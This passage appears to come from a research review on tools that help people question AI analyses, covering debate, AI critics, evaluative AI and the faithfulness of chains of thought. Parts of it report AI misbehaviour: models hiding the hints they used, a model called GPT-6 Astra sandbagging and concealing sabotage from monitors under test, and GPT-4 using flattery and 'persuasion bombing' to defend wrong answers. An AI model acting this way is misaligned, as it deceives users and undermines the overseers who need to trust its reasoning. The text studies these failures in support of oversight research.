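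In alignment annotation, people judge how an AI assistant should respond to a difficult request. The students ranked four sample answers, described an ideal one, and then marked paths through the multiverse as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. Two changed their ideal answer and the other three added to theirs. One student, whose request was for a blog title about curing cancer with cow urine, found that one early assumption had made every answer that followed from it bad. The student could therefore object to that one choice instead of to each bad answer, which is how the designers intended analytical reading to work.

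Among students gathering material for a poem, four reported learning something about poetry from the multiverse, and none did from ChatGPT. But they mostly credited the large number of complete, specific poems rather than the display of decisions behind them, so a plain list of many poems might have helped them as much.

The students did revise their work, but the cause is uncertain. Every student used the multiverse after already thinking about the question once. In the alignment task, they spent about 35 minutes on the multiverse and ten on the ranking. More time with almost any material might have led them to revise. Ye and colleagues did not have anyone rate whether the revised work was better, and relied on the students' own accounts of what had changed and why. Confidence also changed in both directions in the alignment group, rising for three students and falling for two, one of whom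 explained that greater clarity had made them less confident.

Some students felt overwhelmed, which is understandable when the average philosophy multiverse holds 60 decisions and 140 answers, and the average poetry multiverse holds 464 decisions and 632 answers. Others felt steered by the system. A philosophy student worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure", but still judged the system very helpful in the end. A poet objected that the system was pushing ideas on them and asked why they should write about an idea that was not theirs.

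### Alternatives in a business decision

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) presents a system for people who must make a decision based on a long report. The system divides the AI's reasoning into parts, including the goal, assumptions, points of view, a comparison of options, and implications. The user can edit each part before the system generates the next, so a correction to an early assumption carries through to the recommendation.

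For each assumption, the system retrieves passages from the report and labels them on a five-level scale from strong support to strong contradiction. It switches an assumption off if the report contradicts it or offers too little support, but the user can switch it back on. Only assumptions that are switched on influence later parts. The options then appear in a matrix with a score for each criterion, and the user weights each criterion from 1 to 10 with a slider. An option's total is the weighted sum of its scores, so changing a weight can change which option comes first.

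In one scenario, a student chooses a career using a 290-page report on the future of jobs. The system has switched off an assumption about how quickly people can master technical skills, because a chart in the report weakly contradicts it. The student opens the chart, decides his own situation matters more here than the report, and switches the assumption back on.

Chang and colleagues had 13 people make two decisions from documents, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and write a rationale for each. Raters who did not know which system a participant had used judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better. Participants could also steer and repair the reasoning as it developed, and often preferred Criticality.

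Blind rating is stronger evidence than the students' own reports, but it measures how well a person justified a decision rather than how good the decision was. Criticality also ends by drafting a summary with a recommendation, trade-offs and evidence, and participants may have borrowed from it. Because the two systems differ in many ways, the study can't show how much of the advantage came from seeing assumptions or from comparing options.

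### Which question should the analysis answer?

A system can also offer alternative readings of the question itself. *Intent Graph* (Yang, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for exploring data when the question is still vague. In its example, an analyst at a film company has data on 3,201 films and wants to know what characterises successful ones. The system offers three readings: which factors drive success, how success differs between categories of film, and how it has changed over time. It gives them confidence scores of 94%, 38% and 22%, but keeps all three available.

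A second graph links ideas to columns in the data. "Success" could mean box office takings, which are in the data, or critics' approval, for which the data include only ratings, some more suitable than others. The system alerts the analyst that a column is a substitute before she builds a chart on it. As she works, the interpretations she has not pursued stay on the screen, each with the number of next steps still available from it. Two of the three interpretations lead her to the same analysis, a comparison of ratings across genres, which the system displays once with both routes to it.

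Yang and colleagues propose ordering the options by how much each would change the analyses that follow, rather than by how plausible it seems. If two definitions of success lead to the same chart, the analyst loses little by not choosing between them, but a less likely definition that leads to a different chart deserves attention. The current system only approximates this ordering, using relevance and the availability of data. So far they have presented a design and a worked example. They plan a study of 10 to 12 practitioners but have not yet evaluated the system with analysts, so there is no evidence on whether people reason better with it.

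### The power to pick the alternatives

Whoever writes the list of alternatives can steer the reader. In the pay example, the four results are 0%, 0%, 21.4% and 33.3%. Suppose the designer adds a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of salaries in each group before averaging. It gives a gap of 26.1% across the whole company and zero within each department. Either version is a defensible addition, but the median of the five results is 21.4% if the designer adds only the company-wide version and 0% if the designer adds only the departmental one, so the choice could support opposite headlines.

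Running every combination prevents this trick, because both versions would appear. But a designer could list two ways of adjusting for department and only one way of not adjusting. Combined with two kinds of average, these would give six results, four of them zero, so the median would also be zero. This is a reason to distrust the middle of a specification curve, which participants in the 48-person experiment used as an anchor and the researchers used as a benchmark. The pattern of boxes is harder to manipulate. In all of these versions, it shows zeros where the analysis adjusts for department and large gaps where it doesn't, so a reader who looks for the choice that separates the results reaches the same conclusion.

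Leaving out an option does more damage than adding one. If the designer left out the company-wide comparison, every column would show zero, and the reader would probably feel more confident than if they had seen only one figure.

Defaults and recommendations also influence what reviewers conclude. By default, Criticality switches off assumptions that the report doesn't support, but a report can omit something true. If a company's pay report doesn't cover how managers assign people to departments, the assumption that managers steer women into the lower-paid department might start out switched off. In the 48-person experiment, two participants wanted the agent to mark its preferred analysis. A mark would make a crowded display easier to use, but it could also restore the anchoring that the display had weakened.

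None of this makes a single answer more neutral. An AI that reports only one pay gap has also chosen among the alternatives, and its reader is less likely to notice. A list of alternatives may be biased, but critics can at least see and challenge the selection, provided that readers don't assume the list is complete.

Selective reporting is a separate risk, because the same display that helps a reviewer spot a convenient choice also lets an author pick the result they prefer. Two participants in the experiment raised this concern, and another described choosing the analysis that best reflected their own beliefs. An interface can't stop someone from copying one column into a report, but it could attach the full curve to any exported figure, so that the next reader sees where the figure falls among the rest.

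Other safeguards concern how the list of alternatives is compiled. Fixing the full grid before estimating any alternative, as the finance project did, keeps results from influencing the selection. Yang and colleagues add that a system should either base each exclusion on a stated rule or show it as a judgement that the analyst can inspect and reverse. Drawing options from several models would reduce dependence on the tendencies of any one model. Reviewers should also be able to add their own options, which neither the experiment's display nor the conceptual multiverse allowed.

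Designers can also test a list of alternative analyses for gaps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point to a benchmark that scores an agent by how many of the valid analyses it finds, rather than by whether it reaches one correct answer. Experts have to list the valid analyses first. They can do this once for a well-studied dataset and reuse the list, but an auditor with a new set of accounts has no such list.

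## Does hearing the case against a conclusion improve judgement?

An auditor without a list of valid analyses can still look for the strongest argument against the analysis she is reviewing. Organisations appointed people to raise objections long before AI could do it, and psychologists have tested how well the practice works.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against a plan, with authentic dissenters, who argue against it because they think it is wrong. People who faced an authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions to a problem than people who faced a devil's advocate. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think up more support for the view they already held.

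A likely reason is that people can answer an objection that someone was assigned to raise without seriously considering that they might be wrong. An AI model told to attack a conclusion is also a devil's advocate, and it would defend the same conclusion if told to. Reviewers who know this may discount its objections. But an AI can attach evidence to an objection, and a reviewer can check that evidence regardless of why the AI presented it.

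### Scoring evidence against rival explanations

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* is a structured technique that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. It is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured view. The analyst lists several explanations, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each of them, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. For the invented company, a small matrix might look like this:

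| Evidence | Managers steer women away from department A | Few women apply to department A |
|---|---|---|
| Women hold 20% of the jobs in department A | Consistent | Consistent |
| Everyone in a department earns the same salary | Consistent | Consistent |
| Half of the applicants to department A are women | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The top two rows fit both explanations, so they give no reason to prefer either. Only the applicant records help decide between the explanations. An analyst who already suspected the managers might have counted all three rows as support.

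In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported a test of analysis of competing hypotheses with 50 intelligence analysts. Some had just been trained in the technique and used it to estimate the probabilities of several hypotheses. The others, from the same cohort, had no such training and could use any method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained analysts' estimates were slightly more accurate. In a later study, trained analysts skipped some of the technique's steps, and the results suggested that it might even increase inconsistency and error.

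An analyst who knows which evidence matters still has to combine it into a judgement, and the matrix gives little help with that. Averaging several analysts' estimates and statistically recalibrating them improved accuracy much more.

### Four ways to present the opposing case

AI interfaces use four main designs to show a reviewer opposing arguments. The table applies each design to the pay report that gives a gap of zero.

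| Design | What the reviewer would see | What the design assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against each explanation of the company's pay, with no verdict | The reviewer will ask for the evidence and can weigh it |
| Debate | One AI arguing that pay is equal and another arguing that it isn't | A false claim is harder to defend than to expose |
| AI critic | A list of suspected faults in the analysis | The reviewer can recognise a false alarm |
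| Several AI roles | Comments from an AI statistician, an AI lawyer and an AI union representative | Different roles will notice different problems |

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes *evaluative AI*, in which the user chooses a hypothesis and asks the system for the evidence for and against it. The system can rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but doesn't have to recommend any. Miller wants people to rely on the evidence instead of a recommendation, and to keep control over which options they explore.

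One way to build such a system is to calculate a *weight of evidence* for each piece of evidence e and hypothesis h:

weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The formula compares how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies it to images of skin lesions, and the user can see evidence for and against different diagnoses. Suppose an irregular border appears in 60% of melanomas and 20% of other lesions. The ratio is 3, and the weight is its natural logarithm, about 1.1, which counts in favour of melanoma. If the border were equally common in both groups, its weight would be zero and, like a row of the matrix that fits every explanation, it would not help the user choose between diagnoses.

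The weight leaves out how common the condition is. If one lesion in 100 is a melanoma, finding an irregular border raises the probability to only about 3%. A reviewer who sees strong evidence for melanoma but no base rate could easily conclude that the patient probably has it.

The evidence that people decide better this way is mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which people who received evidence for each hypothesis were more accurate and less prone to overreliance than people who received a recommendation with an explanation. However, they also rejected slightly more good advice and focused more on the evidence they were given than on their own background knowledge. That focus may help when the evidence is complete, but in the pay report, an executive's memory of how managers filled department A could matter more than anything in the payroll.

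*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes a test that also included a group with no AI and a group that saw both a recommendation and the evidence. In that design, participants saw evidence only when they requested it. They seldom engaged with it, and their decisions did not improve significantly. Evaluative AI depends on users asking for evidence, and someone who accepts recommendations out of haste may not do that either.

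### Two AIs and a human judge

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The aim is to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so a judge who couldn't find an error alone may recognise it once a debater points it out. The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

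Early tests were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a text to write arguments for the right answer and a wrong answer to a question about it. Judges who had not read the full text were no more accurate with these arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again did about equally well with and without the arguments.

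Later experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, mostly from a university debating team. Three other studies used AI debaters: *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024); *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025); and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer.

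| Experiment | Task | What judges could use | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Questions about short stories | Arguments and verified quotes, but not the story | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Questions about short stories | Arguments and verified quotes, but not the story | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | Arguments with citations, and their own knowledge | 70% | 60% |
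| Carro and colleagues | Little-known facts about science and technology | Arguments and their own knowledge | 58% | 49% |

Judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser each time. The story experiments especially favoured debate because the debaters had information that the judges lacked and could prove parts of it. Software checked the wording of quotations from the story, so neither debater could invent them. Khan and colleagues' judges scored 60% without help, so the single adviser also made them more accurate.

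Those judges were not allowed to read the source, but most professional reviewers are. In earlier work, people who could read the stories answered about 89% of such questions correctly, and Khan and colleagues expect at least that accuracy on their own, clearer questions. Judges who saw the debate came close to that level without reading the stories. For a reviewer who has the file, the main benefit might be saving time.

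The result from Carro and colleagues is weaker than the ten-point pattern suggests. Their debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no private source, and each judge read one short debate. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant improvement. But guessing between two answers is right half the time, so debates that merely confused judges into guessing would have raised accuracy by almost nine points. The group with a single adviser started at 51.3%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. Based on the percentages, 53 of 92 judges were right after a debate and 39 of 80 after hearing one adviser, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

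Combining judges' votes helped more than having judges talk. Carro and colleagues found that the majority vote of several judges after a debate was right 62.5% of the time, and weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in groups hardly changed judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

### When debate fails

The debaters' skill seems to matter. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and a single adviser. In 46% of the judges' mistakes in the human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Impatience was another common cause. In a third of the mistakes, the judge had ended the session after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final reasoning.

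Khan and colleagues made AI models more persuasive and had other AI models judge the results. In debates, judges became more accurate because the side with the right answer gained more from the added persuasiveness. In consultancy, where the judge hears a single adviser, accuracy fell because nobody contradicted a persuasive adviser who was wrong. A reviewer who hears only one AI model may therefore be worse off as models become better at arguing.

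Debate also depends on the debaters knowing more than the judge. Carro and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debaters had no private information and debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly. Nor is it safe to replace the human judge with an AI. In Carro and colleagues' own tests without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

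Hearing both sides made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Someone with no information who always said "50%" would score 0.25, so judges did worse than that after one-sided advice and only slightly better after a debate.

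### One-sided advice and false balance

A debate gives both sides equal space even if the evidence overwhelmingly favours one. This *false balance* can make a settled question look open. One-sided advice avoids that problem, but when the advice is wrong, the reader has no opposing case to compare it with.

Rahman and colleagues ran an experiment that allows a rough comparison. They recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. Before each session, participants judged whether a claim was true. The table shows how often their final answers were right after they heard a single AI adviser.

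| Participant's first answer | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 49% |
| Wrong | 75% | 19% |

A wrong adviser talked people out of half their correct answers. The harm was greatest among participants who accepted the consensus, who went from right to wrong in 23% of sessions with one adviser, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptical participants showed no significant difference between the two formats.

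But the adviser was wrong about half the time by design, and a useful AI system should be right much more often. Averaged over all participants, the final answer was right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when the adviser was wrong, compared with 70% after debates. If people responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, one-sided advice would match debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, participants would be right about 79% of the time, nine points more than with debate.

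An average of this kind does not show how many of the adviser's errors a reviewer catches. Suppose the 90% adviser produces 100 findings, ten of them wrong. At the rates above, a reviewer who hears only the adviser would catch about four of the ten errors, and one who hears a debate would catch about seven. The debate would also lead the reviewer to reject about 12 more of the 90 correct findings. On these figures, debate is worth using if a missed error does at least about four times as much harm as a false rejection. The calculation assumes that debates work equally well whichever side the AI would have favoured, which the experiment did not test.

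An interface could combine these formats by showing the AI's own conclusion, the strongest objection to it, and how much evidence supports each. In the three experiments with AI debaters, the researchers assigned the sides, so the judges did not learn which answer the AI would have given on its own. Reviewers at work would usually have that answer, and it could help them weigh the objection or give them a reason to ignore it.

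The value of hearing the opposing case also depends on the kind of disagreement. If the payroll lists 20 women at the wrong salary, an AI that argues for the wrong figure only wastes the reviewer's time. Both sides deserve equal space when the question is whether to adjust for department, because an analyst can defend either answer.

### What an AI critic adds

An AI critic points out possible faults without having to defend a rival conclusion. The idea is that people can often recognise a fault once it is pointed out, even if they would not have noticed it themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by AI. The critics also invented problems, so someone had to check their criticisms.

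Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied how AI help changes an audit. They asked 71 students, most with no experience of auditing AI, to provoke failures in an AI shopping assistant. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. In the assisted session, one AI proposed test scenarios, another flagged failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report. Students could edit or reject anything the AIs produced.

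With help, the average share of tests that provoked a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and students tried more kinds of attack. In one suggested scenario, the student would pose as a worried relative asking which supplements could replace a prescription, an approach the student might not have thought of. The tests that students wrote themselves also succeeded more often in the assisted session, which suggests that some students had learned from the examples.

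Students also left much of the work to the AI. In the assisted session, 33 of the 71 students used only scenarios from the AI. Six described anchoring on its examples, and one of them noticed that their own tests had started to follow the same style. Of 160 reports written with the drafting tool available, students submitted 150 without changing a word. These reports were longer, with a median of 52 words compared with 16, but their length was not a reliable sign of careful thought. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the AI-assisted reports.

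Students also tended to record what the critic had flagged. The critic reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and students chose the same failure category in 96% of those. Park and colleagues counted only 51 of the 310 as successful attacks. The two counts may use different standards, but some students complained that the critic flagged harmless behaviour. Students rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity with AI help and 14% without it. The assisted tests may have provoked worse behaviour, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the critic's influence.

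### The same adverts with and without the critic

Researchers can separate a critic's influence from the faults themselves by showing reviewers the same material with and without the critic's findings. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues did this in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), using short video adverts that their company had generated with AI. Five reviewers checked 120 adverts, scene by scene, for faults such as garbled labels or a product of the wrong shape. They saw an AI critic's findings and had to accept or reject each one. Two people, one of them from the first round, then reviewed 60 of the adverts with the findings hidden.

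| | Findings shown | Findings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes where reviewers marked the product wrong | 58% | 26% |
| The same for the person who reviewed both ways | 57% | 19% |
| Median time per advert | 4.1 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

The critic's findings more than doubled the number of scenes that reviewers marked. Extra time doesn't seem to explain this, since reviewers without the findings still marked only 35% of scenes when they spent at least 4.1 minutes on a review. The findings may also have kept attention from fading. Without them, the person who reviewed both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts and 12% in the last 20. With them, that person marked 61% and 59% of scenes in the same adverts.

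It is much harder to establish whether the additional marks were correct. Reviewers accepted 75% of the critic's findings about products. But when the researchers tested the critic on 120 scenes from other adverts, which people had labelled without seeing its output, fewer than half of its flags were right (a precision of 0.46). Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the two figures need not conflict, because a critic's flags are right more often when more scenes are faulty. Reviewers may also have accepted many false alarms.

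A rough calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on that unknown. In the blind test, 29 of the 120 scenes had a faulty product, and the reported figures imply that the critic flagged about 90% of these and a third of the others. In the main review, it flagged 70% of scenes. If the critic was equally accurate in both, about 65% of the scenes in the main review were faulty and 84% of its flags were right, so reviewers, who accepted 75% of them, accepted slightly too few. If instead only 26% of scenes were faulty, as the reviewers without findings judged, at most 37% of the flags were right, and reviewers accepted at least twice as many as they should have. The adverts in the main review have no blind labels, so the study can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

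The reviewers rejected 153 of the critic's 187 findings about pronunciation, which they could check by listening, so they were not simply agreeing with everything. They accepted 90% of its findings about garbled text but only 61% of those about a product's shape, colour or markings. People may resist a critic better when they can check its complaint quickly.

A critic also influences reviewers through what it doesn't flag. If Agarwaal and colleagues had asked about the script only when the critic found fault with it, they would have dropped the question from 60 of the 88 reviews in which people reported a problem. They therefore ask reviewers every question, whatever the critic flags. Reviewers could also record their own findings before seeing the critic's, a safeguard similar to cognitive forcing, though this would take more of their time.

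### One model in several roles

Some tools have the same AI model play several professional roles. *CritiqueCrew* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for people who design app screens. A user-experience expert, a product manager and an engineer criticise a design and suggest repairs. The roles are meant to reproduce real conflicts, such as when a designer wants an unusual font but an engineer expects it to make the code harder to maintain.

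In two studies with 48 participants in total, the tool led to better designs than an ordinary automatic checker did, and participants preferred separate roles to a single AI expert. The comparison with the checker is weak evidence about the roles, because the tool also let people discuss problems and preview repairs. The comparison with a single expert is better evidence. Chen and colleagues report that the roles increased trust and support for creativity, but a reviewer can trust a group of AI experts more even if the group is not right more often.

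One model playing several experts doesn't provide independent opinions. The AI finance agents described earlier shared habits because they ran on the same model, and an engineer and a product manager played by one model might share its blind spots. Carro and colleagues found a related problem in panels of seven AI judges, some prompted to hold a true belief and some a false one. When all seven ran on the same model, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. An interface that draws its objections from different models may therefore be more useful than one that gives a single model more roles.

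The role is also an analytical choice. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers and identified 17 patterns in the roles that people and language models take when making decisions together. They tried different patterns on clinical cases and found that the choice of pattern could change the model's output and the resulting decision. A designer whose tool consults a lawyer and a statistician but no union representative has chosen whose objections the reviewer will hear.

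Workers at a large technology company raised the same concern when they tried a tool with several AI roles. Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them in 2024 for *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, a study led from Microsoft Research. Each participant discussed a problem from work with AI agents acting as a designer, an engineer and a machine-learning researcher. A fourth agent could summarise the conversation. One participant worried that three perspectives might make a solution seem complete when it had ignored someone it would affect. Nearly everyone spent more than half the conversation with just one agent.

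The participants valued colleagues who challenged them and wanted the tool to do the same. One wondered whether it would ever tell him that an idea was bad. It was unlikely to, because the researchers had instructed the agents to build on each other's responses, which kept disagreement to a minimum. The study shows what people wanted from an AI opponent, but not how they would react to one that persistently disagreed with them. It also didn't measure whether the participants' solutions improved.

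Participants' reactions to unfamiliar ideas suggest that they would be hard for an opposing agent to persuade. They trusted the agents most when a suggestion matched what they were already considering. When it didn't, they wanted sources, and most also wanted the agent to explain why it had chosen that solution over the alternatives.

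## When a reviewer asks the AI why, can the answer be trusted?

In a chat window, the quickest way to question a conclusion is to ask the AI for its reasons. Most of the technology workers who tried the tool with several AI roles wanted reasons whenever an agent suggested something unfamiliar. But the reply can mislead a reviewer, because the stated reason may not be what determined the output. If the reviewer argues, the AI may also defend a wrong answer persuasively or abandon a right one just because the reviewer objected.

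### Reasons that fit the answer but did not cause it

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasons match what determined its output. Suppose the executive's request for a pay-gap figure includes the sentence "The board expects to see no gap." The AI compares men and women within each department and reports 0%. When a reviewer asks why, it replies that analysts usually compare people in similar jobs. That reason is respectable, but if the AI would have reported 21.4% without the sentence about the board, then that sentence decided which figure it reported. The reviewer won't discover this by debating statistical practice with the AI.

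An AI's stated reason for a choice can be sound even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it isn't what led the AI to make the choice. A reviewer who only wants to know whether adjusting for department is defensible can judge the argument on its merits. Faithfulness matters more when the reviewer uses the reason to predict how the AI will treat next year's payroll, or to find out whether something improper influenced this year's figure.

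People also give reasons that did not drive their choices. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned position. The experimenters could tell that position mattered because they controlled it. Researchers now test language models on the same principle.

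### The hint test

In the test, experimenters ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its explanation mentions the cue.

Suppose a model switches to the suggested answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the cue in 10 of those 40 cases. Its score is 25%. Some of the switches would have happened without the cue, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Careful experimenters estimate how many and correct for them.

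Early tests of AI explanations had poor results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose A more often on new questions and explained the choice on other grounds. The researchers checked 426 explanations for biased answers and found one that mentioned the bias.

Both models had written their explanations before answering, as a *chain of thought*, or step-by-step working. Companies have since trained models to write much longer ones. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Chains of thought that left out a hint the model had used were also longer on average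 than those that mentioned it, so a reviewer should not treat length as a sign of candor.

Models reveal that they used a hint more reliably when they need written reasoning to use it. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a version of the test with hints that took several steps to decode, and the models nearly always showed in their chains of thought that they had used the hint. A model can follow "the professor says C" without writing anything down, but it can hardly decode a complicated hint that way.

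Many analytical choices resemble the simple hint. Leaving department out of an analysis takes no calculation, so a model could do it for a reason that never appears in its working.

The hint test covers only cases where a planted cue changed the model's answer, and those may be rare in ordinary work, so a low score does not mean that three-quarters of the model's reasons are false. Even a high score would not show that its stated reasons are reliable, because experimenters can test only for the influences they think to plant.

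### Harder to monitor in 2026

AI companies also read chains of thought to check whether their models are misbehaving. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. It differs from faithfulness because a chain of thought can omit a lot and still reveal what the observer is looking for.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and could sometimes hide sabotage. The Stack quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared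 with previous models.

OpenAI cautions that most of the evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. In its other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that the model was hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That inference fits the contrast between simple and complicated hints.

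These tests are only indirect evidence of whether a reviewer can trust the AI's answer about why an analysis left out department. OpenAI measured whether monitors could catch sabotage and deliberate failure, rather than whether the model gives accurate reasons for an ordinary choice of method. Still, the results give reviewers less reason to expect the real explanation in Astra's chain of thought than in Sol's. Many products also show users only a summary of the chain of thought, which can leave things out.

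Models' reasoning may become even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times so that more of the computation can happen before the model writes its next word. Several AI safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

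### Conversations that compute and conversations that only talk

An AI can answer a follow-up question by running a new calculation or by just producing more text. TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues presented in 2023, runs a new calculation. A user might ask what a disease-prediction model would predict if a patient's glucose were lower. A language model translates the question into a command, separate software runs the prediction with the lower value, and the reply reports the result. The language model can mistranslate the question, but the figure in the reply comes from the prediction model. In the researchers' evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers agreed they would use the system over a point-and-click display of explanations.

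People can prefer a conversational interface without making better judgments with it. In 2025, Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju compared a conversational interface with a dashboard in an experiment with 306 people who decided on loan applications with AI advice. The conversational interface gave participants a better understanding of the system and more trust in it. But participants relied on the AI too much with either interface, and more so when a large language model ran the conversation. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have just heard an explanation believe they understand more than they do.

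When a user asks an ordinary chatbot why the pay gap is zero, it may rerun the analysis, or it may generate a plausible account of the analysis it has already done. The user has no sure way to tell which it did. A designer could help by marking which parts of a reply come from a new calculation and linking those parts to the code.

### Consultants who tried to check the answer

Besides asking why, reviewers often point out an inconsistency, question a figure or propose another answer, and they expect the AI to reconsider. Steven Randazzo and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Warwick studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this with GPT-4. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment.

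Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the researchers tracked 72 consultants and logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 each. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the sample at 244 consultants. The 72 may be the participants in a larger experiment who tried to validate the AI's output.

The researchers coded the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies, using Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

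- Appeals to credibility included apologies that presented an error as minor, displays of careful calculation, and replies that blamed the user for not supplying data.
- Appeals to logic included comparisons, precise-looking figures and new framings of the same analysis.
- Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant, echoing the consultant's language and using "we".

When the consultants challenged GPT-4, it first added statistics and other information that supported its original recommendation. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised more effort, but kept the recommendation. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of all three appeals. Randazzo and colleagues call this *persuasion bombing*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* notes that the volume of unrequested data and analysis could itself overwhelm users and lead them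 to override their own expert judgement.

It is hard to tell from the coding how much of this was illegitimate. Human analysts also show their calculations, bring more data and apologise for slips when questioned sceptically. These replies become a problem when they support a wrong recommendation that the challenge should have changed. Downes doubts that the task has a correct answer and says a business student might reasonably defend an approach against a professor. He also objects that the model dates from 2023.

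An earlier experiment partly resolves the doubt about correctness. In 2023, several of the same researchers reported results from what appears to be the same brand task, designed to have right and wrong answers. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than consultants without it. This result reflects GPT-4's help as a whole, so it does not separate the effect of its replies to challenges from that of its first answer. The model's age is a more serious limitation, because companies have since changed how their models respond to criticism.

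The study also can't show that challenging GPT-4 caused the escalation. Consultants who kept pressing had longer conversations, and every tactic has more opportunities to appear in a longer conversation. To isolate the effect, experimenters would have to assign some people to challenge the AI and others to continue without challenging it, for the same number of turns.

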